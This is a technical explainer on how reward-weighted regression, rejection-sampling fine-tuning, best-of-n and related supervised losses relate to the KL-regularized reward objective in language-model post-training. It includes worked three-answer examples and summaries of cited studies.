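# Supervised losses for preference objectives: reward-weighted regression, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and direct preference optimization

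## The shared objective and the question in dispute

Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a language model that continues text into one that answers questions well. Much of this work tries to raise a reward, a number that measures how good an answer is. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, some procedure scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Several other methods raise the same reward with supervised learning losses. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) weights each training answer by a function of its reward, rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains only on sampled answers that pass a filter, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to classify which of two answers people prefer. All three are simpler to run than RL. Researchers disagree about whether they are themselves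 a form of RL or lack something that RL provides.

### Policies, rewards and preferences

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a whole answer y gives the probability of that answer to a prompt x, π(y|x). In RL, this distribution is called a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this setting is unusually simple for RL. The entire answer usually counts as a single action, the answer does not determine the next prompt, and the score arrives once, at the end. A language model that answers one prompt therefore avoids the long chains of actions with delayed consequences that robots and game-playing programs face, although conversations of many turns bring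 back some of that difficulty.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a set of prompts with answers and raises the average of log π(y|x) over the set. The loss weights every answer equally, however good or bad it is, so answer quality affects training only through the choice of data.

A reward r(x,y) expresses the quality of a response y to a prompt x as a number. For a mathematics problem, the reward can come from a program that returns 1 if the final number matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. No such program exists for a request such as "write a condolence letter", so developers fit a reward model to human judgements instead. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same objective for both cases because only the source of r differs.

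Human judgements usually come as comparisons: an annotator sees two answers to a prompt and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model converts such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r and that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a coin flip, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. To fit a reward model, developers minimize −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the recorded pairs, with y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. This is logistic regression, so even the standard recipe for RL from human feedback (RLHF) has a supervised classification step inside it. Only differences between scores affect the loss. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers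 to a prompt changes nothing.

Bradley-Terry makes the strong assumption that each answer has a single hidden score. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two early RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. Bradley-Terry treats such disagreement as noise around a common scale, but some of it may come from people wanting different things.

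### The objective and its optimum

If training maximized only expected reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, or share it among several if they tied. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. In practice, researchers have seen it as repetitive, less fluent text. A learned reward adds a separate danger, since a narrow set of answers may score highly only because of the reward model's errors.

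The common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model π_ref, the model from which training starts. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p‖q) = the average of log p(y) − log q(y) over answers y drawn from p,

which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The KL-regularized objective for a prompt x is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

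where E is the average over answers y drawn from π, and β > 0 sets the price of departure. Full training averages J over prompts.

The maximum has a closed form, which Lambert derives step by step. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they combine into one:

J(π) = E[r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Now define a distribution that multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward, and divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one:

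π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x). Put this into J and the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum.

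The last equation also implies that any policy's shortfall from the best attainable value is β times its KL divergence from π*. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore equivalent to matching π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior.

Practical algorithms approximate π*, even though its formula is known. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to list, and the network may be unable to represent π*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, and DPO as two ways to optimize the same objective, with DPO using a supervised loss.

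### An example with three answers

A prompt with only three possible answers, A, B and C, makes everything computable. Let β = 1.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference probability × e^reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.215 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 1.087 | 0.467 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.739 | 0.318 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.326, and dividing it by Z gives the last column. Expected reward rises from 0.60 under the reference model to about 1.10 under the optimum. Subtracting the penalty of 0.26 leaves J = 0.84, compared with 0.60 for the reference model. A policy that always answered C would get the full reward of 2, but its penalty would be log 10, or 2.30, so its J would be −0.30, below the reference model's value.

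B stays more likely than C even though C has twice the reward. The reason is a rule that GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, state for any two answers:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

C starts at a quarter of B's probability. At β = 1, its extra point of reward multiplies that ratio by e, to 0.68. C becomes more likely than B when β falls below about 0.72, and at β = 0.1 it has 99.98% of the probability. Two answers with equal rewards keep their reference ratio at every β, so a correct but unusual solution does not become more likely relative to a correct and familiar one.

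With β = 1, reward differences on this scale change the odds only modestly. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10^43. A loss of variety after training can therefore come from the objective, in which case changing only the algorithm would not prevent it.

### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is not symmetric. The reverse KL, KL(π‖π*), averages over answers from the policy in training, while the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), averages over answers from the target π*. In the example, a policy that never gives C and divides its probability between A and B in the same ratio as π* has a reverse KL of 0.38, because the average includes only the answers the policy gives. Its forward KL is infinite, because the target gives C nearly a third of the time and the policy assigns it zero probability.

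The derivation above shows that KL-regularized RL minimizes the reverse KL to π*. Lambert shows that SFT minimizes a forward KL, which equals the average negative log-likelihood of the target's own answers up to a constant. The target of SFT is whatever distribution produced the training data. If that distribution were π*, SFT would be training towards the optimum of the RL objective. A thousand answers drawn from π* in the example would contain about 215 As, 467 Bs and 318 Cs, and plain SFT on them would reproduce those proportions with no reward in the loss. For a real model, though, nobody can draw answers directly from π*. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest viewing methods that filter samples by reward as attempts to approximate a set of answers drawn from π*.

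Textbooks often call reverse KL "mode-seeking", because it lets a model settle on one cluster of good answers, and forward KL "mass-covering". GX-Chen and colleagues caution that these labels apply to models that are too rigid to match the target. A flexible model, such as the one in the example with three free probabilities, can reach the target by minimizing either KL. It is still an open question how the two directions behave when training stops early or data is limited, as is normal for large language models.

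### The policy gradient and its data

RL algorithms for language models mostly use a policy gradient. They sample answers from the model, score them, and follow

∇E[r(x,y)] = E[a(x,y)·∇log π(y|x)],

where the advantage a(x,y) is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. The vector ∇log π(y|x) is exactly what SFT uses. The update differs from an SFT step in the weight a(x,y) and in the origin of the answers. To include the KL penalty, one subtracts β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from each reward.

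In the example, the average reward at the start of training is 0.60, so the advantages of A, B and C are −0.6, 0.4 and 1.4. Sampling A therefore produces a gradient term that lowers A's likelihood. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call such a term a negative gradient in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. SFT has no negative gradients because all its weights are positive.

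If the update had used the raw rewards 0, 1 and 2, no weight would have been negative, but the average step would have been the same. Answer A would still have lost probability, because the three probabilities must sum to one. When the answers are sampled from the current policy, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the answer reduces noise without changing the expected gradient. On a fixed set of answers from another source, subtracting a baseline changes what the loss optimizes, so using negative weights is a substantive choice.

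On-policy data are answers sampled from the current model during training, while offline data are a fixed set of answers collected beforehand. In the example, on-policy sampling yields C once in ten draws at first and more often as training succeeds, whereas an offline set without C contains no direct evidence about it. On-policy sampling does not by itself add new human judgement. Tajwar and colleagues note that in RLHF a reward model scores the new answers, and that this model was trained on the same offline comparisons available to DPO.

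### What "supervised" and "reinforcement" run together

The contrast between supervised learning and RL, as people usually draw it, bundles three separate differences.

One difference between these methods is the form of the loss. SFT and RWR use a log-likelihood with non-negative weights, and DPO uses a classification loss on pairs. A policy gradient weights the likelihood of samples by an advantage that can be positive or negative.

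Methods also differ in the source of the training answers, which may be human writers, another model, an earlier version of the same model, or the current policy. The loss does not determine the source. Tajwar and colleagues, for example, list both an offline version of RWR and one that draws new samples during training.

The goal of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depends on where the answers come from. SFT on human-written answers trains the model to imitate both good and bad writers. If the answers came from π*, the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized reward, the same loss would train the model toward maximizing that reward.

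SFT on human demonstrations and PPO against a reward model differ in all these respects at once, so if PPO yields the better model, we can't tell from that comparison alone which difference was responsible. Korbak and colleagues argue that the goal matters most, and that PPO succeeds because it matches a good target distribution, which makes "reinforcement learning" a poor description of it. Their reasons are that reward maximization degenerates without a KL term, and that a method that minimizes a forward KL and is not equivalent to RL performs about as well as KL-regularized RL. This evidence supports the importance of the target. It is much weaker evidence about how a method should approximate the target, which Korbak and colleagues treat as a separate problem from choosing one.

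In theory the approximation would not matter. Tajwar and colleagues write that RL, DPO and filtered SFT share the same optimal policy, π*, but that reaching it would take unlimited computation and data that cover every relevant answer. Real training has neither, so each method stops short of π*. The dispute is over which of these differences, in the loss, the source of the answers or the goal, changes the resulting model.

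## Weighting answers by their reward

Developers cannot draw training answers from π*, but they can draw them from a model they already have and let some count for more than others. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) does this. It multiplies each answer's log-likelihood by a non-negative function of its reward and otherwise trains as SFT does:

L(θ) = −E[w(r(x,y))·log π_θ(y|x)], with y drawn from μ(y|x).

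Here θ stands for the network's parameters, μ for the policy that generated the answers, and w for the weighting function. The objective the loss optimizes depends on w and μ.

### A lower bound on expected reward

The method is older than language models. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989. They showed that, under certain conditions, the rule is guaranteed to raise the average reward even when it makes large changes to the parameters. Policy gradient updates have no such guarantee for large steps. Their proof maps the rule onto expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting models with hidden variables. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, generalized the argument and used the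 resulting algorithm to control simulated robot arms.

The derivation is short for a single prompt. Let R(y) be a positive reward and V(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y)·R(y) the expected reward. For any distribution q over answers,

log V(θ) = log Σ_y q(y)·[π_θ(y)R(y)/q(y)] ≥ Σ_y q(y)·log[π_θ(y)R(y)/q(y)].

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). EM raises the right-hand side, F(q,θ), by adjusting q and θ in turn.

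In the E-step, the policy stays at π_old and q varies. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from q to the normalized product of π_old and R, so it closes when

q(y) = π_old(y)·R(y)/V(θ_old).

In the M-step, q stays fixed and θ varies. Only the term Σ_y q(y)·log π_θ(y) depends on θ. Because q is π_old reweighted by R, this term equals the average of R(y)·log π_θ(y) over answers from π_old, divided by the constant V(θ_old). Maximizing it means minimizing the RWR loss with w = R and μ = π_old. The two steps together give

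log V(θ_new) ≥ F(q,θ_new) ≥ F(q,θ_old) = log V(θ_old),

so the expected reward cannot fall. The middle inequality requires only that the fit improve, so an M-step that stops early keeps the guarantee. A finite sample weakens it, because the policy may then improve on the sampled answers without improving on average.

If the model is flexible enough to match q exactly, the new expected reward is V + Var(R)/V, where V and Var(R) are the mean and variance of the reward under the old policy. In the three-answer example, adding 1 to each reward gives A, B and C positive rewards of 1, 2 and 3. One round changes their probabilities from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.313, 0.500 and 0.188, and the average reward rises from 1.6 to 1.875. The expected reward stops rising only when every answer that the policy still gives has the same reward.

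If the constant had been 101 instead of 1, the answers would have ranked the same, but the first round would have gained 0.004 instead of 0.275. Peters and Schaal used an exponential transformation of the reward instead of a fixed linear shift, and the algorithm adjusted its scale during training. In a one-dimensional test problem, learning was four times faster with this adaptive transformation than with a fixed one. A simulated arm with three joints then learned to trace a figure of eight after about two hours of real-time training, with motor commands almost identical to the known optimum.

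### Exponential weights and the regularized optimum

With weights w = exp(r/β), adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies all the weights by the same factor and leaves the best fit unchanged. Exponential weights also connect RWR to the KL-regularized objective. If the answers come from π_ref, then π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) equals Z(x)·π*(y|x), and the loss for a prompt becomes

L(θ) = −Z(x)·Σ_y π*(y|x)·log π_θ(y|x) = Z(x)·[KL(π*‖π_θ) + H(π*)],

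where H(π*), the entropy of π*, does not depend on θ. Minimizing the loss therefore minimizes the forward KL from π* to the policy. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the result is π* itself.

A thousand answers from the reference model in the example would contain about 500 As with weight 1, 400 Bs with weight 2.72 and 100 Cs with weight 7.39. The weighted fit gives probabilities of 0.215, 0.467 and 0.318, which are the optimum for β = 1. KL-regularized RL has the same optimum but minimizes the reverse KL to it, so the two methods can give different policies when training doesn't reach it.

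*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) derives nearly the same loss from a constrained problem. It maximizes the expected improvement over the sampling policy subject to a limit on the KL divergence from that policy, then fits a network to the solution by forward KL. The weight is exp((r − V)/β), where V is the average reward in the given situation, so it depends on the advantage, r − V.

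The baseline V is constant for a single prompt and cancels, but it matters when one network has to answer many prompts. Suppose a second prompt has the same three answers but every reward is five points higher. Without V, the second prompt's answers get weights e^5 (about 148) times as large, and the first prompt hardly affects training. Subtracting V removes this imbalance. When Peng and colleagues removed the baseline from their algorithm on simulated control tasks, performance fell noticeably.

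Weights proportional to the reward have a similar bias. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that this training puts more weight on fitting situations in which the expected reward is already high. With a pass-or-fail reward, those are the prompts that the model already solves. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the opposite weighting to language models. It samples K answers to a prompt, estimates the success rate p from them, and multiplies the likelihood gradient of a fixed target answer by one minus the estimate. A prompt that the model solves nine times in ten gets a weight of about 0.1, and one that it solves once in ten gets about 0.9. The estimated weight is correct on average for any K. The method is related to RWR but is not an instance of it, because the weight depends on the model's success rate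 on the prompt and not on the reward of the answer being trained on.

Exponential weights can also change which answer is best if the reward is random. Štrupl and colleagues give a counterexample to an earlier claim by Peters and Schaal that suitable increasing transformations do not change the optimum. One action always gives a reward of 1. A second gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 2/3. Under the weight 3^r, the first action has an average weight of 3 and the second 11/3, so training favours the second. A language model could face the same problem if a judge scores the same answer differently on different occasions. Averaging several scores before taking the exponential would reduce the problem.

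### Repeated rounds and the need for an anchor

RWR was designed as an iterative method: sample from the current policy, weight, fit, and sample again. Each exact round multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/β), so after n rounds

π_n(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(n·r(x,y)/β).

This is the optimum for a penalty of β/n, so two rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.5.

| Rounds at β = 1 | A | B | C | Expected reward | Reward minus KL penalty at β = 1 | Equivalent β for one round |
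|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | none |
| 1 | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 | 1.10 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.332 | 0.612 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.164 | 0.825 | 1.82 | 0.26 | 1/3 |

The expected reward keeps rising, but the KL-regularized objective peaks after the first round and falls well below its starting value by the third. Repeating the update gradually removes the penalty, and the final policy depends on the number of rounds as much as on β. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) and *Online Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning of Flow Matching with Wasserstein Regularization* (2025) use the same multiplicative update. Both fine-tune flow-matching models, which generate data by gradually transforming noise, and the second adds a separate regularizer to the weighted loss.

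Štrupl and colleagues prove that when the weights are proportional to the reward, repeated rounds converge to a policy that maximizes expected reward. With finitely many states and actions, the remaining error shrinks at least geometrically. In the example with rewards 1, 2 and 3, each round multiplies the odds of B against C by 2/3. The proof assumes strictly positive rewards, a starting policy that gives every action some probability, exact knowledge of expected rewards, and a policy that can take any form. A language model trained on a finite sample does not meet the last two conditions. Štrupl and colleagues leave open the case where networks are used as approximations, and expect convergence to a local optimum at best.

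The theorem supports RWR as a way of maximizing reward. But it should concern a developer who wants to stay near the reference model, because the rounds end in distribution collapse.

One way to keep the policy anchored is to draw every batch from π_ref. The target then remains π*, but only a tenth of the answers are ever C. Another is to sample from the current policy π_n and correct the weights:

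w = exp(r(x,y)/β)·π_ref(y|x)/π_n(y|x).

The correction cancels the changes made in earlier rounds. Once the policy equals π*, every answer has the same weight, 2.326 in the example. The update is then plain SFT on the model's own samples, which leaves the policy unchanged on average.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), which applies advantage-weighted regression to language models that receive rewards from another AI system during training, distinguishes two uses of a KL limit. A limit relative to a fixed reference model counters reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in the reward. A limit relative to the current sampling policy keeps each step modest, which makes steady improvement more likely. This second limit moves with the policy, so it cannot prevent the drift in the table. Peng and colleagues took an intermediate approach, using a buffer of the 50,000 most recent samples and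 adding about 2,000 new ones per round. A larger buffer slowed the policy's movement, but the old samples eventually dropped out.

One reason to accept fresh samples despite the drift is that they tighten a lower bound on expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that, when the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, SFT on the correct answers raises this bound, but the bound loosens as the policy moves away from the reference model. This is because the bound replaces the probability ratio z = π_θ/π_ref with 1 + log z, which is never larger. The two are equal at z = 1, but when an answer's probability rises tenfold, the bound counts only a 3.3-fold rise. Sampling from the new policy brings the ratio back to 1, but it also makes the new policy the anchor unless the weights include the correction.

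### Few answers carry most of the weight

A weighted average of a thousand answers can be as noisy as a plain average of far fewer. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w)²/Σ w²,

which equals the number of answers when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single answer dominates. For a large sample from π_ref in the example, the effective fraction is 61% at β = 1 and 25% at β = 0.5. In the second case, the Cs make up a tenth of the answers and carry 61% of the weight.

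Splitting the change into two rounds makes better use of the samples but requires generating and scoring a second batch of answers. The first round, at β = 1, has an effective fraction of 61%, and the second, on fresh answers from the new policy, has 70%. The final policy is the same as after one round at β = 0.5, where the effective fraction was 25%.

Capping the weights takes less work. Peng and colleagues found that weights occasionally grew large enough to make the gradients explode, so they limited each weight to 20. At their setting of β = 0.05, an advantage of 0.15 reaches the cap, and actions with larger advantages get the same weight. The cap therefore changes the target. In the example at β = 0.5 without a baseline, it would cut C's weight from 54.6 to 20. The fitted policy would then give C 37% of the time instead of 61%, and B would again be the most likely answer.

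Neither remedy helps with an answer that is missing from the sample. Ten draws from the reference model miss C 35% of the time, and the loss then has no term that directly raises C's probability. This problem is worse for language models because excellent answers to a difficult prompt may be far rarer than one in ten.

Lowering β makes the concentration worse. In the example, the effective fraction can't fall below 10%, the share of Cs, but in a batch of long answers with distinct scores it can fall to one answer's share of the batch. RWR then amounts to SFT on the best answer in the batch.

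## Training only on the best samples

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) simplifies RWR by allowing only two weights: 1 for the answers that developers keep and 0 for the rest. After the selection, training is ordinary SFT. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt.
2. Score them with a verifier, such as a program that checks the final number or a learned reward model.
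3. Keep the answers that pass a threshold, or the best one for each prompt.
4. Fine-tune on the kept answers, then stop or return to step 1.

Lambert says it is common to sample 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, and describes the method as one of the most widely used and least documented in preference training.

The name comes from statistics, where rejection sampling produces exact draws from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. To draw from π*, the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, one could sample y from the reference model and accept it with probability exp((r(x,y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. In the three-answer example at β = 1, this rule accepts every C, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As. The accepted answers make up 31% of all draws and have exactly the proportions of π*. RFT for language models usually skips the random acceptance and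 keeps every answer above a cutoff, or only the top answer. Its target distribution therefore depends on the selection rule and generally differs from π*.

### What a pass/fail filter targets

Let p(x) be the probability that an answer from the sampling policy μ passes. The kept answers then follow

μ(y|x, pass) = μ(y|x)/p(x) if y passes, and 0 otherwise.

SFT on these answers trains the model towards the sampling policy conditioned on success. Conditioning multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, 1/p(x), so the odds among them don't change. If B and C pass in the example, the probabilities of A, B and C change from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0, 0.8 and 0.2. C remains a quarter as likely as B, even though its reward is twice as high.

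For any policy π that always passes,

KL(π‖μ) = ln(1/p(x)) + KL(π‖μ(·|x, pass)).

The filtered distribution is therefore the policy closest to μ among those that never fail. Its KL divergence from μ is ln(1/p(x)), which is 0.69 for a prompt with a 50% pass rate and 4.6 for one with a 1% pass rate. When μ is the reference model and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, π* approaches this filtered distribution as β goes to zero. An exact filter reaches perfect accuracy without collapsing onto a single correct answer.

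Repeating an exact pass/fail filter has no effect after the first round, because every remaining answer already passes, whereas repeating RWR with a graded reward moves the policy further from the reference model each time. Filtering can still narrow the policy when samples are finite, because a model fitted exactly to a batch that happens to miss answer C would never give C again.

### Fixed data, one round and many rounds

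Behaviour cloning is the RL term for imitating recorded actions by supervised learning. Filtered behaviour cloning imitates only the successful records in an existing dataset. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, interpret removing failures as reward-weighted SFT. If a stronger model wrote the answers, the trained model imitates that model's successes. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) defines RFT this way, with a teacher such as GPT-4 generating perhaps ten answers per problem. RFT can therefore mean training a model on its own successful answers or on another model's.

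In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues (2023) ran a single round of sampling and fine-tuning with the model's own answers. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They discarded solutions with wrong answers or faulty calculations and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They then fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the human solutions and the new ones. Compared with fine-tuning on the human solutions alone, this raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

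The 33-billion-parameter model's accuracy did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after), although it produced the most correct solutions. An average of 88.7 of its 100 samples per problem were correct, but these contained only 2.78 distinct solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3 correct samples and 5.25 distinct solutions. Accuracy was similar with and without duplicates, and three of the four models tested did better without them. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the number of distinct solutions drives the improvement. When they pooled solutions from several models, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 49.3%, but part of that gain comes from learning from other, mostly stronger models.

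Removing duplicates also changes the target distribution. If the accepted answers include 80 copies of B and 20 of C, filtering alone makes B four times as likely as C, but keeping one copy of each makes them equally likely.

Other methods repeat the cycle with the improved model. The Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from a few worked examples. The model writes a chain of reasoning and an answer for each problem, and training uses only the reasoning that led to a correct answer. At the start, the 6-billion-parameter model tested solved fewer than 1% of two-digit additions when prompted with examples. After 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of additions with one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained to give the sums without reasoning. Repetition helped because training on solved problems made other problems solvable, an effect that the exact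 analysis of a single prompt leaves out. STaR remains a common baseline. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes it as putting accuracy first, often with much worse calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) places these loops in the expectation-maximization framework behind RWR. Sampling and filtering form the E-step, and fine-tuning forms the M-step. The paper's variant, ReST-EM, simplifies the earlier Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which trains several times on each batch of samples and raises the reward threshold each time. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 leaves B and C in a four-to-one ratio, while a threshold of 1.5 leaves only C. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) works on small batches and keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

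| Method | Source of the answers | Answers kept | Rounds | Model that each round fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT, as in Yuan and colleagues | Model after SFT | Correct and distinct | One | Pretrained model |
| STaR | Current model, one attempt per problem | Correct | Many | Pretrained model |
| ReST | Current model, plus human answers | Above a rising threshold | Many | Model from the previous round |
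| ReST-EM | Current model | Correct | Many | Base model |
| RAFT | Current model, in small batches | Best per prompt | Many | Current model |

Singh and colleagues found that restarting from the base model gave about the same accuracy on the training task as continuing from the previous round, and much better performance on other tasks. Restarting limits how far the parameters move from the base model, but it doesn't restore the KL penalty, since the new answers still come from the improved policy and the target moves with it. On competition mathematics and programming, ReST-EM improved Google's PaLM 2 models more than SFT on human solutions did. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, which Singh and colleagues attribute to possible overfitting on a small set of training problems.

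### The best-of-n distribution

RAFT's selection rule is best-of-n: draw n answers and keep the one with the highest reward. It also works without any training, as a way of answering users. To find the resulting distribution, suppose that no two different answers have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The winner is y in the first case but not the second, so

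π_n(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

In the example, F is 0.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 1 for C. Best-of-2 therefore gives A with probability 0.25, B with 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56, and C with 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Unlike the pass/fail filter, best-of-2 returns the worst answer when both draws are A, and it raises C's probability relative to B's.

Many papers measured how far best-of-n moves from the reference model with the formula ln n − (n−1)/n, which they took to be the exact KL divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound. One way to derive the bound is to represent each draw from the reference model by a random number u, uniform between 0 and 1. Give each answer an interval as long as its probability, and order the intervals by reward. Best-of-n then picks the largest of n such numbers, which has density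 n·uⁿ⁻¹. Its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is

∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹·[ln n + (n−1)·ln u] du = ln n − (n−1)/n,

because the average of ln u under this density is −1/n. Converting u back into an answer merges all the numbers in an interval, and merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence. The bound follows.

Equality would require the density to be constant within every interval, which is impossible for n > 1 when the number of possible answers is finite. The formula comes close when each interval is very short. If no answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 100, the formula gives 3.62 and overstates the true KL by at most 0.02. For long texts, where the same answer hardly ever appears twice, it is usually accurate. For short answers it can be badly wrong, as in the example:

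| n | A | B | C | Expected reward | True KL | ln n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.560 | 0.190 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.594 | 0.344 | 1.28 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.000 | 0.185 | 0.815 | 1.81 | 1.57 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 2.00 | 2.29 | 3.17 |

The true KL cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30, the divergence of a policy that always answers C, but the formula grows without limit. A researcher who plotted reward against the formula would greatly overestimate how far best-of-64 had moved from the reference model.

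Larger n also brings diminishing returns. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats a single reference answer with probability at most n/(n+1), which is 67% for n = 2, 80% for n = 4 and 94% for n = 16. They also cite several studies in which best-of-n had a better trade-off between win rate and KL than KL-regularized RL did.

### Training a model to match best-of-n

Using best-of-16 to answer users requires sixteen samples for every reply. Best-of-n distillation trains a model whose single answers follow π_n, the distribution of best-of-n winners, so the extra sampling is needed only during training. The simplest version is SFT on the winning answers, which minimizes the forward KL to π_n. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) combines the forward KL with the reverse KL.

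Their method uses a close connection between best-of-n and the KL-regularized objective. When each answer is individually very unlikely, F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ is approximately n·π_ref(y)·F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. This has the same form as π*, with log F(y) as the reward and β = 1/(n−1), so n sets the strength of the KL penalty. Sessa and colleagues also give an exact version, which corrects for answers likely enough to appear more than once.

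The reward log F(y) depends only on an answer's rank. If C's reward in the example rose from 2 to 200, best-of-n would not change, but RWR's exponential weighting would put almost all the weight on C. The logarithm also penalizes bad answers more than it rewards excellent ones. Moving from the 10th percentile to the median adds 1.61, compared with 0.68 from the median to the 99th percentile. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these properties make the reward harder to exploit. They cannot protect against a reward model that ranks a bad answer first, because a large n would then select that answer almost every time.

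To estimate F(y), BOND samples a few answers from the reference model and counts how many score no higher than y. The training loss is a weighted average of two terms:

(1−w)·KL(π_n‖π) + w·KL(π‖π_n).

The gradient of the first term is the SFT gradient on best-of-n winners. The gradient of the second is a policy gradient on the model's own samples, with the rank-based reward and a KL penalty. Sessa and colleagues compared w = 0, 0.5 and 1 on news summarization with n = 8. The equal mixture kept both divergences low and raised the average log rank about as much as the policy gradient alone, and more than SFT on the winners. All three versions had the same target, so the difference came from how each approximated it. This is direct evidence that methods with the same optimum can produce different results, though the comparison covers only one task and a small model.

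Training with a large n takes a lot of compute, because SFT on best-of-64 winners discards 63 of every 64 samples. BOND can instead repeat best-of-2. The better of two best-of-2 answers is the best of four original draws, so M exact rounds equal best-of-2ᴹ, and ten rounds reach best-of-1,024. Sessa and colleagues implement this by periodically replacing the model that supplies the comparison samples with the current policy. This causes the same drift as repeated RWR, because n doubles with every round, which halves the effective β once n is large. The number of rounds therefore has to be limited, just as n would be.

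### Easy prompts supply most of the data

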